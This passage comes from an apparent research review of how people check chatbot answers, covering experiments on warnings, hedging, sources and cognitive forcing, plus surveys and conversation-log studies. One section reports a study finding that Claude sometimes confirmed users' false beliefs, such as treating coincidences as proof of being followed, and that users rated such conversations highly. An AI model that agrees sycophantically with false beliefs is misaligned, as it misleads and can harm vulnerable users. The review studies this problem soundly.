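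People at home can also look things up. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, so those people could catch an error only by thinking. That was enough for a puzzle about a bat and a ball, but a patient checking how ibuprofen interacts with ramipril would need a second source. An experiment that forbids outside sources can't show how often patients would use them. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether their participants consulted other sources.

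The planted errors are also unusual. Shaw and Nave chose the wrong answers that people find most tempting, and Liu and colleagues made theirs subtle and had the chatbot defend them. Some natural errors are more obvious, and users might catch those more often. Bean and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because its models made their own errors.

Several of these studies used models that are now old. This matters less where researchers decided what the chatbot would say, because a newer model would give fewer wrong answers but would not necessarily change how people respond to them. It matters more for Bean and colleagues' result, because a newer model might ask better questions or explain its answer in a way that is harder to misread, and either could reduce the loss between model and user.

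In 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a product built for health advice. *CARE-Bench* cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of written cases that were clear emergencies, and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports an expanded replication with rewritten cases and argues that some of the apparent failure comes from how such tests ask their questions. Tests on written cases can't show what happens when a worried person describes her own symptoms and decides how to act on the reply.

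Results are also encouraging for medical students, who fall between the public and specialists. In the randomized trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model and none of those without it got the diagnosis right.

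Students who have no chance of naming a disease without help lose little by following a model that might name it. These students were also typically in their eighth semester, so they could probably tell which symptoms were worth mentioning and whether a suggested disease fitted the case. The lay people in Bean and colleagues' experiment lacked that training, which may partly explain why they gained nothing from models that did well on their own.

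## Experiments on warnings, sources and other prompts to check

People often follow a chatbot's wrong answers, so researchers have tried prompting them to check, using warnings, hedged wording, highlighted text, links to sources and lists of questions to look up. General warnings have little clear effect. More specific help often leads people to reject more wrong answers, but some kinds also make them reject right ones, and even with the most effective kinds, people still miss many errors.

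Both effects matter, and it also matters which of the four steps in the simple model an aid improves. For instance, a warning may help our patient see that an answer needs checking, but it does not help her find the error.

### General warnings

Models have mostly stopped adding medical disclaimers to their replies, so the remaining warning is the line of small print near the text box. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's version of this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three written cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Some students, chosen at random, saw the warning displayed prominently, and the rest didn't.

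Students switched in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. The odds of switching were 1.09 times as high with the warning (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). This interval corresponds to a switching rate of about 8% to 32% with the warning. The trial found no effect, but it can't rule out that the warning halves or doubles the rate at which students follow the chatbot.

The trial also provides little evidence about how warnings affect trusting members of the public, because the students gave ChatGPT's advice little weight. On a scale often used in research on advice, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully, they gave it a weight of 0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier studies. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students' trust was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it. People in the puzzle experiments followed about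 80% of the wrong advice they looked at, so a warning could have reduced their reliance much more.

The students had also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the feedback, whereas the patient asks about ibuprofen because she doesn't know the answer. The researchers wrote each case to include the signs of both diseases, so neither switching diagnoses nor refusing to switch was clearly right. A trial like this can show whether a warning makes people more stubborn, but not whether it makes them better at telling good advice from bad.

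The warning may have made students think a little harder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who were warned tended to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who weren't warned. This difference could be due to chance.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used questions that have right answers. About 400 people attempted two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The logic advice was right about half the time. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify and adapt it to their problem, because the chatbot might not know the full context.

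Bo and colleagues examined cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. On the logic questions, people without the reminder followed 66% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice. With the reminder, they followed 71% and 44%. A designer would want both changes, but neither of two more elaborate aids in the same experiment achieved both.

But the evidence for it is weak. Neither change is clearly larger than chance would produce. Bo and colleagues rely on the ratio between the two rates, which is statistically significant (p = 0.04). They tested this ratio for each of three aids, once on the logic questions and at three scoring thresholds on the jars. Only this one of the twelve tests was significant, which could easily be luck. The reminder also didn't significantly improve final accuracy on either task.

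Participants couldn't consult outside sources, so when told to verify an answer, they could only think again. The same reminder might be more effective at home, where a patient could look things up. It might also be less effective, because she would see it under every reply for months. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed warning, much as hospital staff stop noticing alarms that are usually false.

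Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings are among the easiest aids for an organization to deploy but have the "weakest and most mixed effects". They also describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which an intervention focused on sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false AI-written claims.

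### Answers that show doubt

A warning under every reply can't help the patient decide which replies to check, but hedged wording can if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

People certainly respond to hedging. In an older trivia experiment, people could either accept a model's answer or look it up themselves. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often they accepted answers with different openings:

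| Opening of the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Small changes in wording greatly affected trust. People trusted "pretty confident" far more than "pretty sure", though few could say how the two differ. If a model chooses between such phrases for style, its readers will check the wrong answers.

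Blanchard and colleagues' review also includes a 2023 experiment on hedging in medical search. Participants answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI search tool that was wrong on half of them. They agreed with 80.9% of the tool's answers when it gave them plainly, and with 74.8% when some answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". With this hedging, the share of questions they got right rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

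This is an improvement, but people who had no AI tool got 74.2% right, mostly by searching the web. Hedging therefore only brought people back to about where they would have been without the tool, though a tool with fewer errors would look better in this comparison. The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

### Highlighting the doubtful part

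A designer can also mark the words that a model is least sure of. In an early study of this idea, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose a delivery vehicle. Participants had to find which SUV in each pair had more cargo space relative to its length.

The first experiment, with 90 people, compared an ordinary search engine with a search tool built on GPT-3.5. People who used the GPT-3.5 tool were faster and more satisfied, and they were about as accurate as search engine users when the tool gave correct information. But for the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, in the last pair of cars, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task called for the figure with the seats folded down. This made the roomiest car look like the smallest, and people relied too heavily on the incorrect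 figure.

In the second experiment, some people saw colours that marked how confident the model was in the information. Spatharioti and colleagues report that the colours substantially increased how often people spotted the incorrect information, and that their decisions became more accurate while most other measures stayed the same.

Bo and colleagues had much less success with similar highlighting on logic questions. Words that GPT-4o had generated with low probability appeared in pink or red. People followed less of the wrong advice (38% instead of 56%), but also less of the right advice (52% instead of 66%, a drop that could be due to chance). They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and their confidence grew more after wrong decisions about whether to follow it than after right ones.

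The difference may be that some highlighted words are easier to check than others. A doubtful cargo figure is a single fact that a buyer can look up again. A red word in the middle of a logical argument could mean that the argument is weak, or only that a synonym was almost as probable. Bo and colleagues note that the colours reflect uncertainty about words rather than meaning, which few readers would guess.

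This kind of general wariness becomes harmful when a model is usually right. Suppose a chatbot contradicts its users' own answers 100 times and is right in 90 of those cases. If people reacted to the highlighting as they did on the logic questions, they would follow about two fewer wrong answers and 13 fewer right ones. Bo and colleagues gave wrong advice about half the time, so the highlighting looks much better in their experiment than it would with a good model.

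### Sources and explanations

Links to sources mainly affect the second step, making the check, because the patient no longer has to find a source herself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the experiment that used questions most people get wrong, is the best test of whether this works. Its 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered half of them correctly and half incorrectly. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but not run their own searches.

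Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. When answers had no links, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. Links without an explanation worked better, raising agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowering agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%.

People still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one for every question that had links. When Theta gave a wrong answer with links, people opened one about a quarter of the time.

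People who opened a link still mostly missed Theta's errors, even though the sources were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't open one. This gap may exaggerate the benefit of opening a link, since the people who chose to do so were probably more careful anyway.

Links can also reassure people who don't open them. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. When Theta was wrong, people followed its answer less often with links, but their average confidence in their final answer was higher, at 5.43 out of 7 compared with 4.92 without links or an explanation.

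Some of the wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answer from Theta was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by accident and in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the difference. Still, people accepted most of these answers even though each explanation contained evidence against its answer. The researchers suggest that software could look for and highlight contradictions.

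Whether a chatbot should explain its answers depends on how often it is right. Let p be the share of right answers. If people behave as they did in this experiment, then

accuracy with links only = 73.4% × p + 31.8% × (1 − p)

accuracy with links and an explanation = 79.9% × p + 23.1% × (1 − p)

People would get more questions right with links and an explanation than with links only whenever the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, they would get 77% of questions right with both and 71% with links only. Links only are better for catching errors, but adding an explanation can still produce more right answers because explanations also persuade people to accept what is true. Someone deploying a chatbot for trivia should probably include explanations, but where an uncaught error could damage a patient's kidneys, it may be worth giving up some right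 answers to catch more wrong ones.

Real chatbots' links are also sometimes broken, irrelevant or invented. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of medical questions, broken or irrelevant links made some participants realize that the model had hallucinated. Readers who never open the links would see only an answer that appears well sourced.

Many participants in that study checked answers even when the interface gave no sign of uncertainty, because they knew AI makes mistakes. The researchers think they may have checked partly because the questions were medical and the interface displayed its links and search tool prominently. Other participants wrote that they trusted the AI. When the interface showed the model's uncertainty, several participants complained that they couldn't tell where the numbers came from, so they didn't know what to do with them.

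### Making people do some of the thinking

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them wait for it or make their own decision first. The idea predates today's chatbots. Blanchard and colleagues' review includes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that applied cognitive forcing to nutrition decisions, where some of the AI's suggestions were wrong.

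Bo and colleagues tested a version for language models in which people had to work out what the chatbot was recommending before they could follow it. On the logic questions, GPT-4o argued for an option without saying which one. For the jars, it set out a calculation but left off the last step.

This reduced reliance on wrong advice more than the reminder did. On the logic questions, people followed 37% of the wrong advice instead of 56%, and 58% of the right advice instead of 66%, though the second drop could be due to chance. On the jars, where any movement towards the advice counted as following it, they followed 57% of the unhelpful advice instead of 85%, but also 67% of the helpful advice instead of 91%. Bo and colleagues suspect that some people didn't think the sum was worth doing and just kept their first guess, in which case they would have avoided errors in the advice without finding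 them.

The method also takes longer. Bo and colleagues divided the time people spent on the advice by the time they had spent on the question. For the jars, this ratio was nearly twice as high when GPT-4o left the answer incomplete as when it stated it. People also found the incomplete advice less helpful. A company that made its chatbot withhold the last step would probably lose users to one that didn't, so this design suits settings where someone can require it, such as a classroom.

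All of Bo and colleagues' participants had to answer alone before seeing any advice, which is itself a mild form of cognitive forcing. The comparison group was therefore probably more careful than ordinary users. Someone who normally asks the chatbot first might benefit more from having to think, or might find it more annoying.

### Help from an AI in finding the error

Even people who check an answer may not know what to look for, and an AI might be able to tell them. This matters for research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise models that know more than they do.

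Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely they thought each of two possible answers was, then read GPT-4's answer. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without other AI tools, and gave their final judgment. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

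People with the research questions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants spent about 16 hours each on research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

Many of the research questions were unlikely to help. Legal, medical and language experts thought that, for each of the twelve problems GPT-4 got wrong, at least one of the six research questions was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But on average they judged only 39% of the questions useful in this way, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had labelled high priority. Users would therefore have to work out which questions to pursue, and those who could do so might have little need for them.

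Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, though their confidence rose more when the answers were right. Participants often reasoned that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One who could not follow a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

Some increase in confidence after a clean search is reasonable, but how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that the search would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to

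0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 81%

With a search that exposes 80% of wrong answers, it would rise to 94%. Someone who mistakes the first kind of search for the second will be far too confident. If participants had judged their searches correctly, the errors they found should have lowered their average confidence in the wrong answers, but it rose. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have taken support for any one of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion.

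In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people chatted freely with GPT-3.5 about similar questions, and about half of them also read the model's arguments for each of the two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who didn't see the arguments were right 69% of the time, and those who did were right 73% of the time, which wasn't clearly different from the model's score.

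Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. On the factual questions, people who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who ended up wrong, and those who exchanged none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy works well as long as people know some things the model doesn't, but it involves no real checking, so it stops helping once the model knows more than they do.

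Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on questions with two possible answers, and they say little can be concluded from the failures about scalable oversight in general. They didn't test longer debates between AI systems, and experts might do better than freelancers who had never studied surgery. The help in the main experiment also came from the same model that had given the answer, so it may have missed the same things. A second, independent model could be more useful, as the traffic light based on three models may have been for physicians.

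### Knowing that an answer is probably wrong

Some aids tell people where an AI tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this on 225 people, using simulated classifiers rather than language models. They had to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a note whenever the AI was weak on that kind of item, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

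Each task had two kinds of item on which the AI was weak, six in all. The notes helped people correct significantly more errors on only one of the six, which was telling red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones. People already had the skill to catch these errors and only needed to know when to use it. They did well alone, did much worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and recovered when the note told them not to trust the AI.

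The results were very different for the fake reviews. People working alone were right only 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and the notes made no significant difference on the reviews where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, always giving the opposite answer would be right 80% of the time. Participants had the information to do this, but evidently few did.

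In this case people noticed the problem but failed to correct it. Most experiments can't reveal such failures because they make correction too easy, and participants often only have to click the other answer. A patient who learns that chatbots are bad at drug interactions has a harder problem because she has no opposite answer to choose. A warning would help her more if it also told her to ask a pharmacist.

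Blanchard and colleagues say that these descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance in all three tasks. Cabrera and colleagues' own results are weaker. People given the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone in two of the three tasks, but they were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who saw only the AI's answers. Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence for targeted warnings limited. They also found no study that compared risky and safe subjects in the same experiment, so nobody has shown, for example, that people check a dose more carefully than a date.

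The table compares the aids. Where a row gives two percentages, they are the shares of answers that people followed without the aid and with it. The rows come from different tasks, so a larger change in one row doesn't show that its aid is better.

| Aid | Step it targets | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning, tested by Kıyak and colleagues | Seeing the need | Unknown, as the cases were ambiguous; switching stayed at about 15% | Unknown, for the same reason |
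| Reminder after each answer, tested on logic questions by Bo and colleagues | Seeing the need | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71%, possibly chance |
| First-person hedging in medical search | Seeing the need | Agreement fell from 80.9% to 74.8% for right and wrong answers together | Included in the same figure |
| Highlighting, tested on car choices by Spatharioti and colleagues | Seeing the need | People spotted substantially more errors | Decisions improved overall |
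| Highlighting, tested on logic questions by Bo and colleagues | Seeing the need | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52%, possibly chance |
| Leaving the answer unstated, tested on logic questions by Bo and colleagues | Making the check | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58%, possibly chance |
| Links only, tested in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Making the check | 78.2% → 68.2% | 67.2% → 73.4% |
| Explanation only, same experiment | Finding the error | 78.2% → 82.8% | 67.2% → 78.2% |
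| Links and an explanation, same experiment | Making the check and finding the error | 78.2% → 76.9% | 67.2% → 79.9% |
| AI-written research questions, tested by Recchia and colleagues | Finding the error | No improvement; confidence rose just as much | Confidence rose less than without them |
| Notes on where the AI fails, tested by Cabrera and colleagues | Seeing the need and correcting the error | Better correction for one of six kinds of item | No clear change on items without a note |

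## What users say they check and what their conversations show

A notice that chatbots can make mistakes is useful only to people who don't already know it. In surveys, most Americans say they know this, and most users say they check at least some answers. Records of real conversations and searches show less checking, though they miss much of what people do elsewhere.

### What people say about checking

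Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The sample matched the population on age, sex, ethnicity, region and income. Three of the five authors work at Google, which makes Gemini, and the other two work at the Ad Council Research Institute, part of a nonprofit that produces public-service advertising.

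Seventy percent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said it rarely does, and 2% said it never does. People who used AI and people who didn't gave similar answers. Most respondents also thought that AI at least sometimes gets facts wrong and makes up things that don't exist, so they knew about hallucinations even if they didn't use the word.

But "sometimes" is vague. Our patient could believe that chatbots sometimes make mistakes, yet put the chance of an error about ibuprofen at one in a thousand and so have little reason to check. Some respondents wanted the information she lacks. One asked, "What categories are more reliable? What % of errors are found?"

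Kelley and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check AI's results. They received 951 answers, about the same as the number of respondents who used AI, and 890 were relevant. Of those 890 people, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, while 24% said they check rarely or never.

Only 25% of respondents mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, which is what this report means by verification. Some people "check" an answer by reading it over for tone, grammar or relevance, which would not reveal an error such as a wrong dose. The share who compare sources is probably higher than 25%, though, because many people answered a three-part question with little more than "yes".

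About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when an error is hard to spot. One respondent had a better rule, which was to look up every answer before acting on it unless they knew the subject well enough to judge.

Some people who don't check said they use AI only for entertainment or other things that don't matter. Others said they use it to save time and see checking as an extra step. Some said they checked at first but stopped once they came to trust the answers, although a short run of right answers is weak evidence about the error rate.

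Others trust AI because of where they think its answers come from. One person wrote, "No I trust it because it has access to the entire internet". But another respondent checked everything because AI gets its information from Reddit and other sites where anyone can say anything.

The survey also asked people to highlight phrases they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. People marked "AI can make mistakes" as helpful about 1.5 times as often as unhelpful, and "Verify the results" 4 times as often. Kelley and colleagues therefore advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to tell users how to check.

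This advice fits the experiments in which general warnings had little clear effect. Kelley and colleagues also recommend telling users that AI is constantly improving, another message respondents liked. Google has an obvious interest in that message, and it could give people a reason to check less. The survey didn't test how either message affects behaviour, and people won't necessarily check more because they like a phrase.

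### Trust and checking

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people to test whether, as we would expect, people who trust chatbots more check them less. Of the respondents, 91% used chatbots at least weekly. On a five-point scale, 67.3% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 36.6% agreed that they generally trust its answers.

The correlation between the two was almost zero (r = .01, 95% confidence interval −.15 to .17). Pyae concludes that frequent users check out of habit, as a writer proofreads, rather than because they distrust the chatbot. One participant wrote that they usually trust the chatbot when they give it all the necessary data, but that they always check the response.

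Trust and checking may still be weakly linked. Five participants gave the same response to every question on the scale, which makes trust and checking appear to rise together, since someone who ticks "agree" throughout agrees with both. Without these five, the correlation is −.12, with an interval from −.28 to .04. Pyae also measured trust and checking with only one question each, and such rough measures tend to hide real correlations. In the puzzle experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, so trust may affect what people do more than what they say about checking.

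Pyae's participants were also an unusual group, volunteers from technology-oriented online communities. More than half were aged 18 to 24, about 70% were students, and three-quarters worked in or studied computing or engineering. They have probably seen chatbots fail at mathematics and programming, where errors are fairly easy to recognize. Several mentioned wrong calculations or invented references as reasons for doubt.

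Respondents did at least seem to know which kinds of content need care. When asked what they always verify, 68.0% chose facts, 51.6% numbers and 36.6% creative ideas. Choosing what to check by the kind of content is closer to the skill that catches fluent errors than waiting for something to look odd, but the survey doesn't show whether respondents do these checks or find the errors when they do.

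### How users reply to answers

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines what users type after receiving an answer. It uses two public collections of conversations. ShareChat contains chats that people published from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, a search service that answers in prose. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share for research.

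Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message and had a language model label the 489,283 pairs. In 368,644 pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers and carried on without visible objection after the rest.

This 28.7% combines two kinds of reply, which Biswas and Lin call checking and challenging. A user who asks "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" is checking the answer, and one who says it is wrong or proposes a correction is challenging it. Biswas and Lin don't report the overall split between the two. Immediately after accepting an answer, users checked the next one 8.2% of the time and challenged it 10.1% of the time. Users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 34.6% of the time.

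If a long conversation followed these patterns throughout, users would check about 12% of the answers they responded to and challenge about 18%. These estimates are rough, since they add up to slightly more than 28.7%, but they suggest that users challenge answers more often than they check them.

To challenge an answer, a user needs something to check it against, such as their own knowledge, another source or a program that won't run. A patient who knows nothing about ramipril can only ask the chatbot whether it is sure, which shows skepticism but doesn't verify the answer.

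Conversations also varied widely around this average. Biswas and Lin looked at 18,847 conversations with at least five answers of this kind. In the most skeptical tenth, users questioned or disputed at least 70.6% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those that began with a request for writing. Errors are hard to miss when software crashes, which may explain some of the difference.

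People seem to have questioned newer models more. In WildChat, the rate of questioning rose from 20.1% for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to 34.8% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. If users relaxed as models improved, we would expect the rate to fall. But different people may have used each model, and for different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that better models make people more careful.

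The labels are also imperfect. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. If all the mislabelled acceptances were really questions or objections, the true rate would be about 40% instead of 28.7%.

More importantly, Biswas and Lin didn't check whether the answers were right. A user who disputes a correct answer counts the same as one who catches a dangerous error, so the 28.7% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

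### Answers that mention authority

Answers often give users little to check. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers appealed to outside authority, with phrases such as "research suggests" or mentions of experts, but only 1.33% included a web address. A reader may think that someone has already checked the claim without having a source to consult.

The real gap is probably smaller. A reviewer examined about 20 of the answers flagged for authority language and found it in only two-thirds of them, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. The saved conversations also leave out many links that users saw. Web addresses appear in only 0.5% of Perplexity's saved answers, although showing sources is one of its main features. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often today's chatbots show their sources.

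Users questioned or objected to answers with a link more often than answers without one. After adjusting for platform and type of task, the ratio of these checks to acceptances was about 1.7 times as high for answers with a link. Links may help users see problems, or chatbots may include them more often on subjects that people already argue about.

Hedging made much less difference. The same ratio was 1.10 times as high when an answer expressed uncertainty. Biswas and Lin counted common phrases such as "may be", which readers may barely notice, so this result doesn't contradict the experiments in which "I'm not sure" made people more cautious.

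### Clicks on AI summaries

Search engines are useful for studying checking because researchers can see what people do next. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of these produced an AI summary above the ordinary results.

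People clicked a source link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether on 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. Yet 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

By comparison, people in the experiment with the fictional AI Theta opened a link for about a quarter of the wrong answers that included links. They knew that researchers wanted them to judge each answer, but most people using Google don't have that goal in mind.

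A missing click does not always mean that someone failed to check something they should have. Someone who wants to know when a film came out can reasonably read the summary and leave. The searches that produced summaries also differed from the others. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches with one or two words, many of which probably came from people who just wanted to reach a website. The difference in click rates, 8% compared with 15%, may therefore partly reflect what people were looking for.

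The records also miss some checks. After most searches, people either searched Google again or went to a site that wasn't among the links, and some of them may have been looking for confirmation. Pew Research Center had to repeat the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so a few people may have seen something different when they searched in March.

Several survey respondents told Kelley and colleagues that they check AI by searching Google. If our patient searches Google to check an answer about ibuprofen and reads only the AI summary at the top, she is checking one model's answer against another's. That can expose an error, but less reliably than a page written by a pharmacist would, because both models may have learned from the same sources.

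### Why the figures don't match

It is tempting to conclude that 75% of people claim to check while only 28.7% do. But the studies counted different things:

| Source | What it counts | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | People who say they check AI results at least sometimes | 75% of 890 people | How many answers each person checks |
| Pyae | People who agree that they double-check before acting | 67.3% of 153 people | How many answers each person checks |
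| Biswas and Lin | Answers that users question or dispute in their next message | 28.7% of 368,644 answers | Checks outside the chat |
| Pew Research Center | Visits where people click a source link in an AI summary | 1% of visits | Checks on other sites or in later searches |

The survey and the conversation records could both be accurate. Suppose three-quarters of users check one answer in three, and the rest never check. Three-quarters of users could then truthfully say they sometimes check, even though users would check only a quarter of all answers.

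Users probably check less often than they say in surveys, because people tend to give answers that make them look good. Most people know that a careful person would check, and someone who hasn't done so recently may still write "I always check". The surveys provided no way to compare these claims with behaviour.

The conversation records have the opposite problem, because they miss checks made outside the chat. If the patient reads the reply, looks in a drug database in another window, then asks the chatbot about something else, Biswas and Lin's method counts her as accepting the answer. The method also relies on the user's next message, so it leaves out the last answer in every conversation. That is roughly one answer in six for a conversation of average length in these collections, and it may be the answer the user acts on. People who ask one question and leave don't appear at all.

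The collections may not represent ordinary use either. People may be more likely to publish chats in which they caught an embarrassing mistake, which would make users look more skeptical than they are. On the other hand, Anthropic warns that public datasets lean towards casual use, where users have less reason to check.

To measure the gap properly, researchers would need to ask people how often they check and then record what the same people do in the chat and in their browser. They would also need to know which answers were wrong.

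### Conversations that confirm a false belief

Some users never question an answer because it agrees with what they already believe. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. (The lead author is not the Sharma who counted medical disclaimers.) They studied "disempowerment", which they define as a conversation leading someone to believe false things, adopt values that aren't their own, or act against their values. Claude models classified the conversations so that no one had to read them.

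Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category covers cases where Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Conversations about personal matters were more likely to have at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment. The rate was about 5% for health and wellness, compared with less than 1% for software development.

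In the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, Claude's most common problem was agreeing too readily with the user. It seldom invented the false belief itself. For example, when some users thought that conspirators were following them, Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof. Most users sought this kind of confirmation and built on it, and few tested whether what Claude said was true.

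Ordinary advice about spotting errors helps little here, because an answer that repeats the user's own mistake doesn't clash with anything they know. If our patient asks, "Ibuprofen is fine with my tablets, isn't it?", and the chatbot agrees, she may feel she has just checked.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, even when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's suggestions in ways that went against their values, and many of these users said they regretted it. Users can give a failure a low rating once they recognize it, but a company that relies on ratings to find errors will miss errors in conversations that users liked.

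This is weak evidence about how most people supervise chatbots. The flagged conversations were rare, and many involved people in distress. The classifier may have been less likely to flag a conversation if the user's objections led Claude to correct itself, which would make objections look rarer than they are. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether the user later asked a friend or a doctor. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude, though a company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to publish these findings.

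### Which failures the data support

Among the four ways to fail as a supervisor, not knowing that a model wrote the text is the one these studies cover least. The survey respondents were answering questions about AI, and most people in the conversation records had chosen to use a chatbot. Some people who searched Google may not have noticed that the summary came from AI, but browsing records can't show whether they did.

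Most people seem to know that models make mistakes, at least in the United States. Only a fifth of Americans in the survey thought mistakes were rare or nonexistent, and those who said "rarely" did know that mistakes happen. A fifth is still a lot of people, and some of them will ask models about medicines.

Most people know that models make mistakes, but the best explanation of the data seems to be that they don't see when a particular answer needs checking. Some wait until an answer looks wrong, and others stop checking after a run of good ones. This would also help explain why people in the puzzle experiments followed about 80% of the wrong advice they looked at. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because none of the surveys or records shows what people did with answers known to be wrong.

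For the same reason, these studies can't show how many people lack the means to judge an answer. Some respondents asked Kelley and colleagues for instructions on checking, which suggests that more people want to check than know how.

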